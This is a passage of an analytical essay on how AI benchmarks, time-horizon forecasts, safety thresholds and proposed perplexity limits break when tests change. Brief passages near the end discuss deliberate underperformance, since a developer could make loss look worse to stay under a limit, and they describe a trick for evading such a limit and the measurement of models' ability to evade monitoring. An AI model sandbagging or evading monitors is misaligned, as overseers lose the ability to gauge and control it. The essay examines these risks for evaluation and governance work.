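Plotting 99.4% after the old record of 80.3% would be a mistake, because the instructions, the grading and the models' access to the internet changed at the same time. Clearer instructions and fairer grading raised scores, while cutting off the internet lowered the scores of models that had been copying from it. Dan and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed, whereas METR had separated the effect of its new software from that of its new tasks.

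Stored patches could partly link the old scores to the new ones. In 474 of the 642 tasks, only the grading or the shared set-up changed, so testers could regrade old models' patches with the new software and use the transcripts to exclude copied solutions. The other 168 tasks need fresh runs because models now receive different information. Fresh runs of older, weaker models would be the most useful, since Opus 5 fails only four tasks.

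### A procedure for retirement

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, had proposed rules for such decisions before either withdrawal. They list seven grounds for retiring a benchmark:

- saturation
- leaked answers
- an unbalanced mix of questions or answers
- a high rate of errors in the answer key
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
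- a change in the meaning of the task or its labels

Full retirement means nobody should use the benchmark on current or future models. Partial retirement removes or repairs the bad parts and keeps the rest under a new version number. Correctable errors usually call for partial retirement, while a pointless task usually calls for full retirement. San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds.

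Whoever retires a benchmark starts by assessing it against these grounds, then publishes a report and notifies users. The report gives the reasons and evidence for retiring the benchmark, a timetable, any available replacement, and instructions for interpreting past results. If the benchmark's developers won't do this, a government body can, provided that the developers can appeal.

By these rules, Pro qualified for partial retirement, since engineers could repair most of its faults. Verified is harder to classify. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that removing leaked items may be enough, but this requires identifying them, so full retirement was reasonable. OpenAI's February announcement gave reasons, evidence and a replacement, but no corrected scores or method for interpreting the old ones.

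The framework would not have prevented the bad recommendation, because it calls for a replacement benchmark but does not require anyone to audit the replacement to the same standard. One of its sample reports, a partly fictional notice retiring the original SWE-bench, recommends SWE-bench Verified.

It also requires too little to keep results comparable over time. That sample report marks all historical results as invalid for comparison, which ends the series. Another, for a smaller version of SWE-bench, has users recalculate old results without the faulty tasks, which preserves the series. Neither requires anyone to run the same models on the old and new tests. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that testers can immediately apply a new benchmark to models already tested on the old one, so requiring this overlap would add fairly little work. Their advice that regulators discourage the use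 of retired benchmarks could even hinder it, unless their exception for research applies.

Few models had available scores on both Verified and Pro. Scale Labs, part of the company behind Pro, reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified, while the two best on Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1%. Scores from two models of nearly equal ability are enough to show that Pro is harder, but not to determine the slope of the line relating scores on the two tests.

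Replacing a benchmark can also make composite scores from before and after the change incomparable. In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark in its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. After the swap its index score rose from 65 to 76, although the model had not changed.

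## Forecasts and claims of acceleration that rest on joined scales

A forecaster who drew a line through Artificial Analysis's coding index would have counted GPT-5.5's 11 extra points as progress and projected them forward. The test can also change after a forecast is made, so that the forecast is settled by a different test from the one it was based on. Ajeya Cotra of METR ran into both problems with a forecast for 2026.

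### A forecast that outlived its test

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 hours and the 80th about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra later explained that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and that extending that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because the recent trend might be faster.

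Later that month METR replaced suite 1.0 with suite 1.1. A forecaster who starts from Opus 4.5 and extends the trend for models released since 2023 to the end of 2026, about 13 months, gets 26 hours using the old suite's figures (289 minutes, doubling every 165 days). The new suite's figures (320 minutes, doubling every 131 days) give 45 hours, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile. The difference comes from the change of suite, not from any improvement in the models. Cotra knew in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and that these would change the mix of tasks somewhat, but set the problem aside.

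By 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval runs from Opus 4.5's estimate to almost three times the year-end forecast, so the new estimate alone couldn't show that the forecast was wrong. Cotra relied partly on simpler evidence. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

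Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, "if we could measure this". Unlike the January forecast, which was about a number METR would publish, this one is about a number METR might never be able to produce. Cotra also wondered whether time horizons still make sense at that length, since people can usually split a month-long project into smaller pieces. A colleague had suggested using the calendar time a large team would need. That might be a better measure of difficulty, but METR would have to link the new unit to the old one.

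In November, Kinniment and colleagues moved METR's series to its second-generation tasks, so anyone who scores the January forecast on METR's latest figures will be using the second successor to the test the forecast started from.

Cotra also forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169. Epoch can still calculate the index in December whatever happens to any one benchmark, but it will use a different set of benchmarks (37 in January, 41 in the current version), and it re-estimates the old scores along with the new ones. It would be fairer to judge the forecast by whether the best model scores 15 points higher than January's leader, Gemini 3 Pro, on the same edition of the index.

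### What METR's staff expected

In an informal poll, METR staff forecast the same year-end horizon. The organizer posted the results in a comment on the prediction-market page *Best METR time horizons in 2026*. The questions allowed for a change of metric, applying only if METR was still reporting something analogous to its existing measure. On that condition, the average probability was 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours (12 respondents) and 29% that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents). Respondents put the chance that the question could be settled at only about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than 8 hours.

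Multiplying 60% by 68% gives about a 41% chance that METR would report a comparable figure above 16 hours. A reader who saw only the 68% would think the chance was much higher.

The condition also excludes some of the cases that matter most. A shortage of long tasks limits measurement most when models improve quickly, so METR is more likely to have no usable number in those years. The 29% may therefore understate how likely the respondents thought it was that a model would actually be able to do 32-hour tasks. A trader on the same page also said that the result might depend on the method METR announced for longer tasks.

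### Reading a revised suite as faster progress

The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* treated suite 1.1 as showing that progress was much faster than METR had estimated. It compared METR's old headline figure, a doubling every 7 months, with a new one of about 3.5 months. The new figure is roughly midway between the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 (4 months) and the one for 2025 alone (3 months), whereas the old figure covers all models since 2019.

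Most of the difference therefore comes from leaving out the early years. METR had already suggested, using the old tasks, that horizons might have been doubling every 3 to 5 months in 2024. The revision left the doubling time over the whole period unchanged and shortened it by about a fifth for models released since 2023, which is much less than the halving in the post.

Commenters disputed the speed-up, arguing that growth in the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3 and that Opus 4.6 lay roughly on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. METR computes the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so the 50% horizon can jump without the 80% horizon only if the curve gets flatter. Models may have become less consistent, but a few careless failures on short tasks would also flatten the curve. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6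 estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Detecting a change of speed

Detecting acceleration requires comparing two slopes, which is harder than measuring one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how well a joined scale can detect it. The researchers simulated models whose rate of improvement suddenly rose two-, four- or eightfold, generated benchmark scores for them, and fitted the scale to those scores. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models' estimated capabilities, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

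When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling within 2 to 3 months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

In simulations with steady progress, the method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that progress doubled in speed during a given period, and that the method never misses a doubling. In 100 such periods, it would correctly detect 10 accelerations and falsely detect about 34, so fewer than a quarter of its detections would be right. The researchers recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

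On real data, the method found a change in the rate of improvement in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterward. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the researchers' threshold of a factor of two.

### How a new test can imitate or hide a speed-up

In these simulations the difficulty of new benchmarks rose steadily, so the 38% doesn't include false alarms caused by an abrupt change of tests.

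Suppose the best models improve by 10 points a year, with a new release every six months. After a year the testers switch to a new test, and a linking error makes every later model score 3 points too high. The first release after the switch appears to gain 8 points in six months, or 16 a year. A straight line fitted from the last result on the old test onwards has a slope of 13 points a year after two new releases and about 11 after four. A constant error therefore looks most like acceleration in the first few months, which is when an early-warning method is supposed to respond. An error of 3 points in the other direction would hide part of a real speed-up for about as long.

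An error in the new test's slope scales every gain measured on that test by the same factor. In the first section's worked example, assuming a slope of 0.5 instead of 1 doubled the measured progress from model A to model B. The opposite mistake would make a real doubling of speed look like no change. Epoch estimates each benchmark's slope from the models tested on it, so such errors are most likely for a new benchmark with few good scores.

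### Whether separate scales confirm each other

The usual reply is that the 2024 speed-up appears on more than one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October. A faulty link between benchmarks in Epoch's index could not have caused the change in METR's results.

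METR's series is the stronger evidence here, because METR has tested all the leading models from GPT-4 onwards on suite 1.1, so no change of test falls near the bend. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes does not explain the bend either. The models of 2023 and early 2024 were mostly in that range, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. This probably made progress before the bend look too fast and the speed-up too small.

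But the two scales are far from independent. They cover many of the same models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls the two charts essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. It argues that the acceleration in both could be an artefact of how people choose tests.

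Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) widened the comparison to four series: its general index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2's machine learning tasks. The first three sped up. Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other curves fit about as well, so the data couldn't determine a precise rate.

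These three results shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The mathematics index shares FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME with the general index. All three series also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models for such tasks.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

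The series are good evidence that progress on automatically checkable programming and mathematics tasks sped up during 2024, but estimates of the speed-up vary. Even for METR's time horizon, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4, a speed-up of 75%, while Epoch later estimated 40%. There is much less evidence of a speed-up on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

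### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported a possible second speed-up, this time at a single company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

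The published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also repeated the calculation in other ways:

| Calculation | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

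METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first is a linking problem, because later progress will look too fast if the few tests and models that connect Anthropic's internal results to public ones understate its older models.

Anthropic has also changed the tests behind the scale. It used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that every value on the chart shifted slightly. The post uses AECI values to predict METR time horizons, so it had to re-estimate the relation between the two scales. The most useful check on METR's estimate would be to calculate both slopes using only tests taken by models from both before and after October 2025.

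Outsiders can't do this, because Anthropic has not released the underlying scores. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. The AECI estimate is therefore the part of the case that outsiders can examine, while METR's confidence depends largely on evidence they can't see. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

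The estimated speed-up also depends on where the bend in the trend is placed. When Anthropic introduced the AECI in April, it showed the trend with bends at different models. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that a bend at Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.86 times, while a bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 4.28 times. There was so little data after the bend that Mythos Preview's high score had a large effect on the slope.

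That score could also have been a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that METR's data on unreleased models rules this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found that this matched the data well, with the new slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump raises all later forecasts by the same amount, while a steeper slope raises them by more each year.

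Some evidence for a speed-up doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. After METR's report, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's trend also steepens in late 2025 on the ordinary Epoch index. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when Anthropic's had not. On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale training of reasoning models, and progress in the best models overall did not speed up twice. This makes METR's measurement more believable but weakens its tentative judgement that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

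The uncertainty grows when forecasters build on the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up improvements in algorithms by more, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, because growth in computing power also contributes to progress. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Because the figure for algorithms is uncertain, Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 times, which gives 4 to 9 times for researchers' work, and then raises this to about 10 times to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

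METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 becomes a speed-up of about 3 in researchers' work under the same reasoning, using the narrower range of 2.5 to 3 and leaving out the last adjustment. The ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9, become about 1.4 and anything from 15 to 23. Cotra's post then argues that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. An extrapolation from 1.1 would differ greatly from one from 2.9, and much of the difference comes from how analysts draw the trend.

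The public evidence is good enough to say that Anthropic's models probably improved faster after late 2025. It can't establish that the speed doubled.

### Wording a forecast question

Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by deciding in advance how to handle a change in the test. Cotra could have specified suite 1.0, the 50% success rate and METR's central estimate in the January question, then added a conversion rule. One such rule would multiply the forecast by the median ratio of new to old horizons among the five most capable models measured on both suites. For suite 1.1 that ratio is 1.18, so a forecast of 24 hours on the old suite becomes about 28 hours on the new one. The rule is crude, since none of the five models had a horizon longer than six hours, but it would have settled the conversion before forecasters saw the result.

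The question also needs a rule for results near the test's limit. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on suite 1.1 unreliable, so forecasters could treat everything above that as a single outcome. If METR stops reporting a comparable number, or runs no models on both versions, forecasters should count that as a separate outcome with its own probability rather than cancel the question. METR's staff put the probability of that outcome at about 40%.

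A question about acceleration has to specify in advance the date when the trend changes, which models count, and which tests make up the scale. It should treat a one-off jump and a change of slope separately, and both should be resolved using tests that models from before and after that date have taken. These rules are unnecessary for a question about whether a newer model beats an older one on the same version of a test, because rescaling can't change which of the two scored higher.

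## Company thresholds and laws that need a stable measure

Forecasters can cancel a question when its test is retired, but a company that has promised to hold back dangerous models still has to decide whether to release the next one. The company and lawmakers who want to hold it to its promise need a threshold that means the same thing after the tests change.

### Thresholds in words and in scores

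Under their safety frameworks, some AI developers name in advance an ability that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological weapons. The developers then assess whether a model has the named ability. In one kind of assessment, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

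A threshold worded this way can outlast any benchmark because it doesn't mention one. But checking whether a model has crossed it is expensive, and the answer is often unclear. If 20% of 50 novices succeed with the model and 10% of another 50 succeed without it, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the testers could not rule out that the model made no difference.

Repeating the study later creates another problem, because novices in the comparison group may have better tools by then. Suppose that in the first study 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. Two years later, other software lets 20% succeed without the model, while 30% still succeed with it. The model's measured contribution has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10, although the people using it are as dangerous as before. A company would need to decide in advance whether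 its threshold applies to the model's contribution or to the final success rate.

A threshold defined by a test score is much easier to check, but it depends on the test remaining valid. For example, if OpenAI had defined a risk level as a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's faulty tasks might have kept a model below that score no matter how capable it became.

Companies can also combine several tests into one judgement. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic added its version of the Epoch index to the evaluations it runs under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can keep using an index or a panel of experts when one test is dropped, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new judgement came from a more capable model or from a different weighting of the evidence.

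### How new tests can move a threshold

OpenAI's change of biological design tests in September 2026 shows that how close a model appears to a warning level can depend on the tests used, even when the ability of concern stays the same. On the retired tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 0% of the warning level for protein binding and 13% for DNA design. On two of the new tests, protein function and virus–host interaction, it reached 67% and 60% of the warning levels.

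An official following only the retired tests would have thought the model was far from the line, while one following the new tests would have thought the same model was more than halfway there. These percentages don't measure distance on a common scale, so they can't show how far the practical threshold moved, or even in which direction. The old tests were also faulty, and the new ones may well give a more accurate picture.

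Suppose a company's warning level on an old test is 30%, and the replacement test is one unit harder on the scale from the first section, with the same slope. A model at the old warning level would score about 14% on the new test, so the company would have to lower the threshold to about 14% to trigger the warning at the same level of ability. If it keeps 30% because that looks like the same standard, a model can gain another unit of ability before it triggers the warning. At two units a year, the pace in the earlier worked example, the warning would come six months late.

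To find the 14%, the company has to run the same models on both tests. When the models' results conflict, as OpenAI's did on its design tests, experts have to set the new warning level by judging what a given score would allow someone to do. This is reasonable, but it starts a new series of measurements.

### Published frameworks, audits and lines drawn in computing power

States are turning company promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

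When companies publish their thresholds, outsiders can compare this year's with last year's, but the comparison can mislead them if the wording is the same and the tests behind it have changed. An auditor could check for this by asking the company which tests it has retired, why it retired them, and how at least two models scored on both the old and new versions. The company would have to run both versions while it still had the older models and before the old test saturated, so an auditor who first asks in 2028 may find that nobody did so in 2026.

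In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wants governments to turn frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's into widely mandated safety bars for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The essay also explains why such a bar would be hard to set. Current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, and as AI surpasses people in more areas, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

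Lawmakers can avoid capability tests by regulating models according to the computing power used to train them. Computing operations are easy to count, and the count has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score. But the same amount of computing produces more capable models each year. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China relied largely on the assumption that training larger models on more text was the way to make AI more capable. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer.

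Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, and in many cases far fewer, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These include models that advanced the frontier. A rule that covered only models above 10²⁶ operations would miss them, because the measure, though stable, would have become less closely connected to danger.

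### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI has proposed another measure that doesn't depend on a changing set of tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

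Perplexity applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

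loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = exp(loss)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Researchers mostly report the loss, which they also call log-perplexity.

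GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

A quiz question no longer separates two models once both answer it correctly, but their loss still can. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 98% and the other 99%, the second has about half the loss on that token. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

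Pretraining loss can be tracked over time without linking scores from different tests, as long as it is measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes an OpenAI series that covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of code from the company's own codebase. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were both introduced and retired within that period.

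The measure has a floor, because no model can predict every token with certainty. For example, a programmer may choose between two equally good variable names, and nothing earlier in the file reveals which. Nobody knows where this floor is, and Pachocki lists that among the proposal's difficulties. If the floor were 0.60, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same reduction would remove only 17%. Loss therefore can't saturate the way a quiz does, but equal reductions may not stay equally hard or important.

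### What has to stay fixed

Comparing loss over time most obviously requires using the same test text, since code is more predictable than conversation and some code is more predictable than other code. OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but it has used its internal code as the test only since GPT-3.5. Extending the published series back to 2019 on the same scale would require running the older models on that code.

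The text also has to stay out of the training data. A model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly, so its loss there is close to zero. At a loss of 0.80, memorising just under 3% of the tokens would lower the average by 0.022, as much as OpenAI's models improved in a typical year from 2022 to 2025. Private code is less likely than a public quiz to leak into the training data, but near-copies can exist elsewhere, for example in an open-source library that the company's engineers adapted.

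A less obvious problem is that loss per token depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well still has a total loss of 900, but its loss per token is 1.00. It looks worse by 0.10, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this effect.

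OpenAI's series may contain such a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text and a higher loss on each. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress after GPT-4. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

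The shape of the loss curve matters because the decline sped up sharply. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.76, models would reach that range in five to six months at the new rate, but in about three to four years at the old one.

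Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. METR pointed out in a research note of 5 December that the Epoch index and METR's own index, MCI, show no matching break in their trends. Its possible explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss reflects what a model can predict without writing out any reasoning, while index scores include whatever it gains by reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its usual reports.

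Even a perfectly measured loss is not enough to tell what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI learned only afterward that important mathematical results appeared at about 0.76. To set a limit below the level at which a model could help build a biological weapon, a regulator would have to know that level in advance.

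### What a limit on loss would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

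The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model by rewarding successful answers. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Loss (approximate) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
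| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3's index score is 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

The index is itself a scale made by joining benchmarks, with little data linking Anthropic's models to other companies', and its mix of benchmarks may favour reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Still, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is far larger than the roughly 3-point shifts from Epoch's revisions, so an error in the scale is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Coding ability is also highly relevant to automated AI research, so a limit that ignored it would miss one of the main dangers.

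Loss and capability sometimes improve together. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's report, the November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A falling loss can therefore be a useful warning, but a steady loss is weak reassurance because capability can still rise, as it did from GPT-4o to o3.

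Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the limit. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. Under a limit, developers would want their models to look weak, so a test would also have to catch deliberate underperformance.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could evade a perplexity limit. The company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler changes could be hard even to define as cheating. For example, a company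 might change its tokenizer for good technical reasons, or train its models to predict several tokens at once.

The third objection is that if pretraining were capped, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because it can push a model's behaviour away from what its developers intended. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A measure that worked well when nobody was trying to stay below it could therefore become less informative, and possibly harmful, once it became a limit.

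These objections are stronger against a limit on loss alone than against Pachocki's actual proposal. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a difficulty, and the proposed limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman likewise tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

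Larsen and colleagues think that a limit on pretraining loss would still do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They accept that companies may already have pretrained models good enough to reach superhuman AI research through later training alone. They think this makes the proposal incomplete and is a reason to add other limits. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when someone relaxed or broke it. They would prefer to restrict progress on those methods as well.

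### Who would measure it

At present each company would measure itself. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company has no particular meaning at the other. Readers can compare the slopes and bends of the two curves but not their heights. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the units differ as well as the data. Even slopes should be compared with some care, because the same improvement in a model could lower the loss more on one company's code than on the other's.

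A common model would solve this if one company let the other's auditors run it, but a line through one or two models would leave the same uncertainty as any other link. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Loss would need to be reported per character, and the companies could not see the text. Auditors could also keep one set of text frozen and write a new set each year, as NAEP runs a frozen test beside an updated one. If a model improved far more on the frozen text than earlier results on both sets would predict, the auditors would suspect a leak.

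Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The additional measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous, and a company could not keep its figures low just by leaving pretraining unchanged. But they bring back the problem that loss avoids, because developers would have to measure overall capability with tasks that models eventually solve, and ability to evade monitoring with monitors that developers keep improving. If one year's model evades 10% of the checks and the next year's evades 5%, the new model may be worse at evasion, or the monitor may be better. To find out which, developers would have to run the old model against the new monitor, or the new model against the old monitor.
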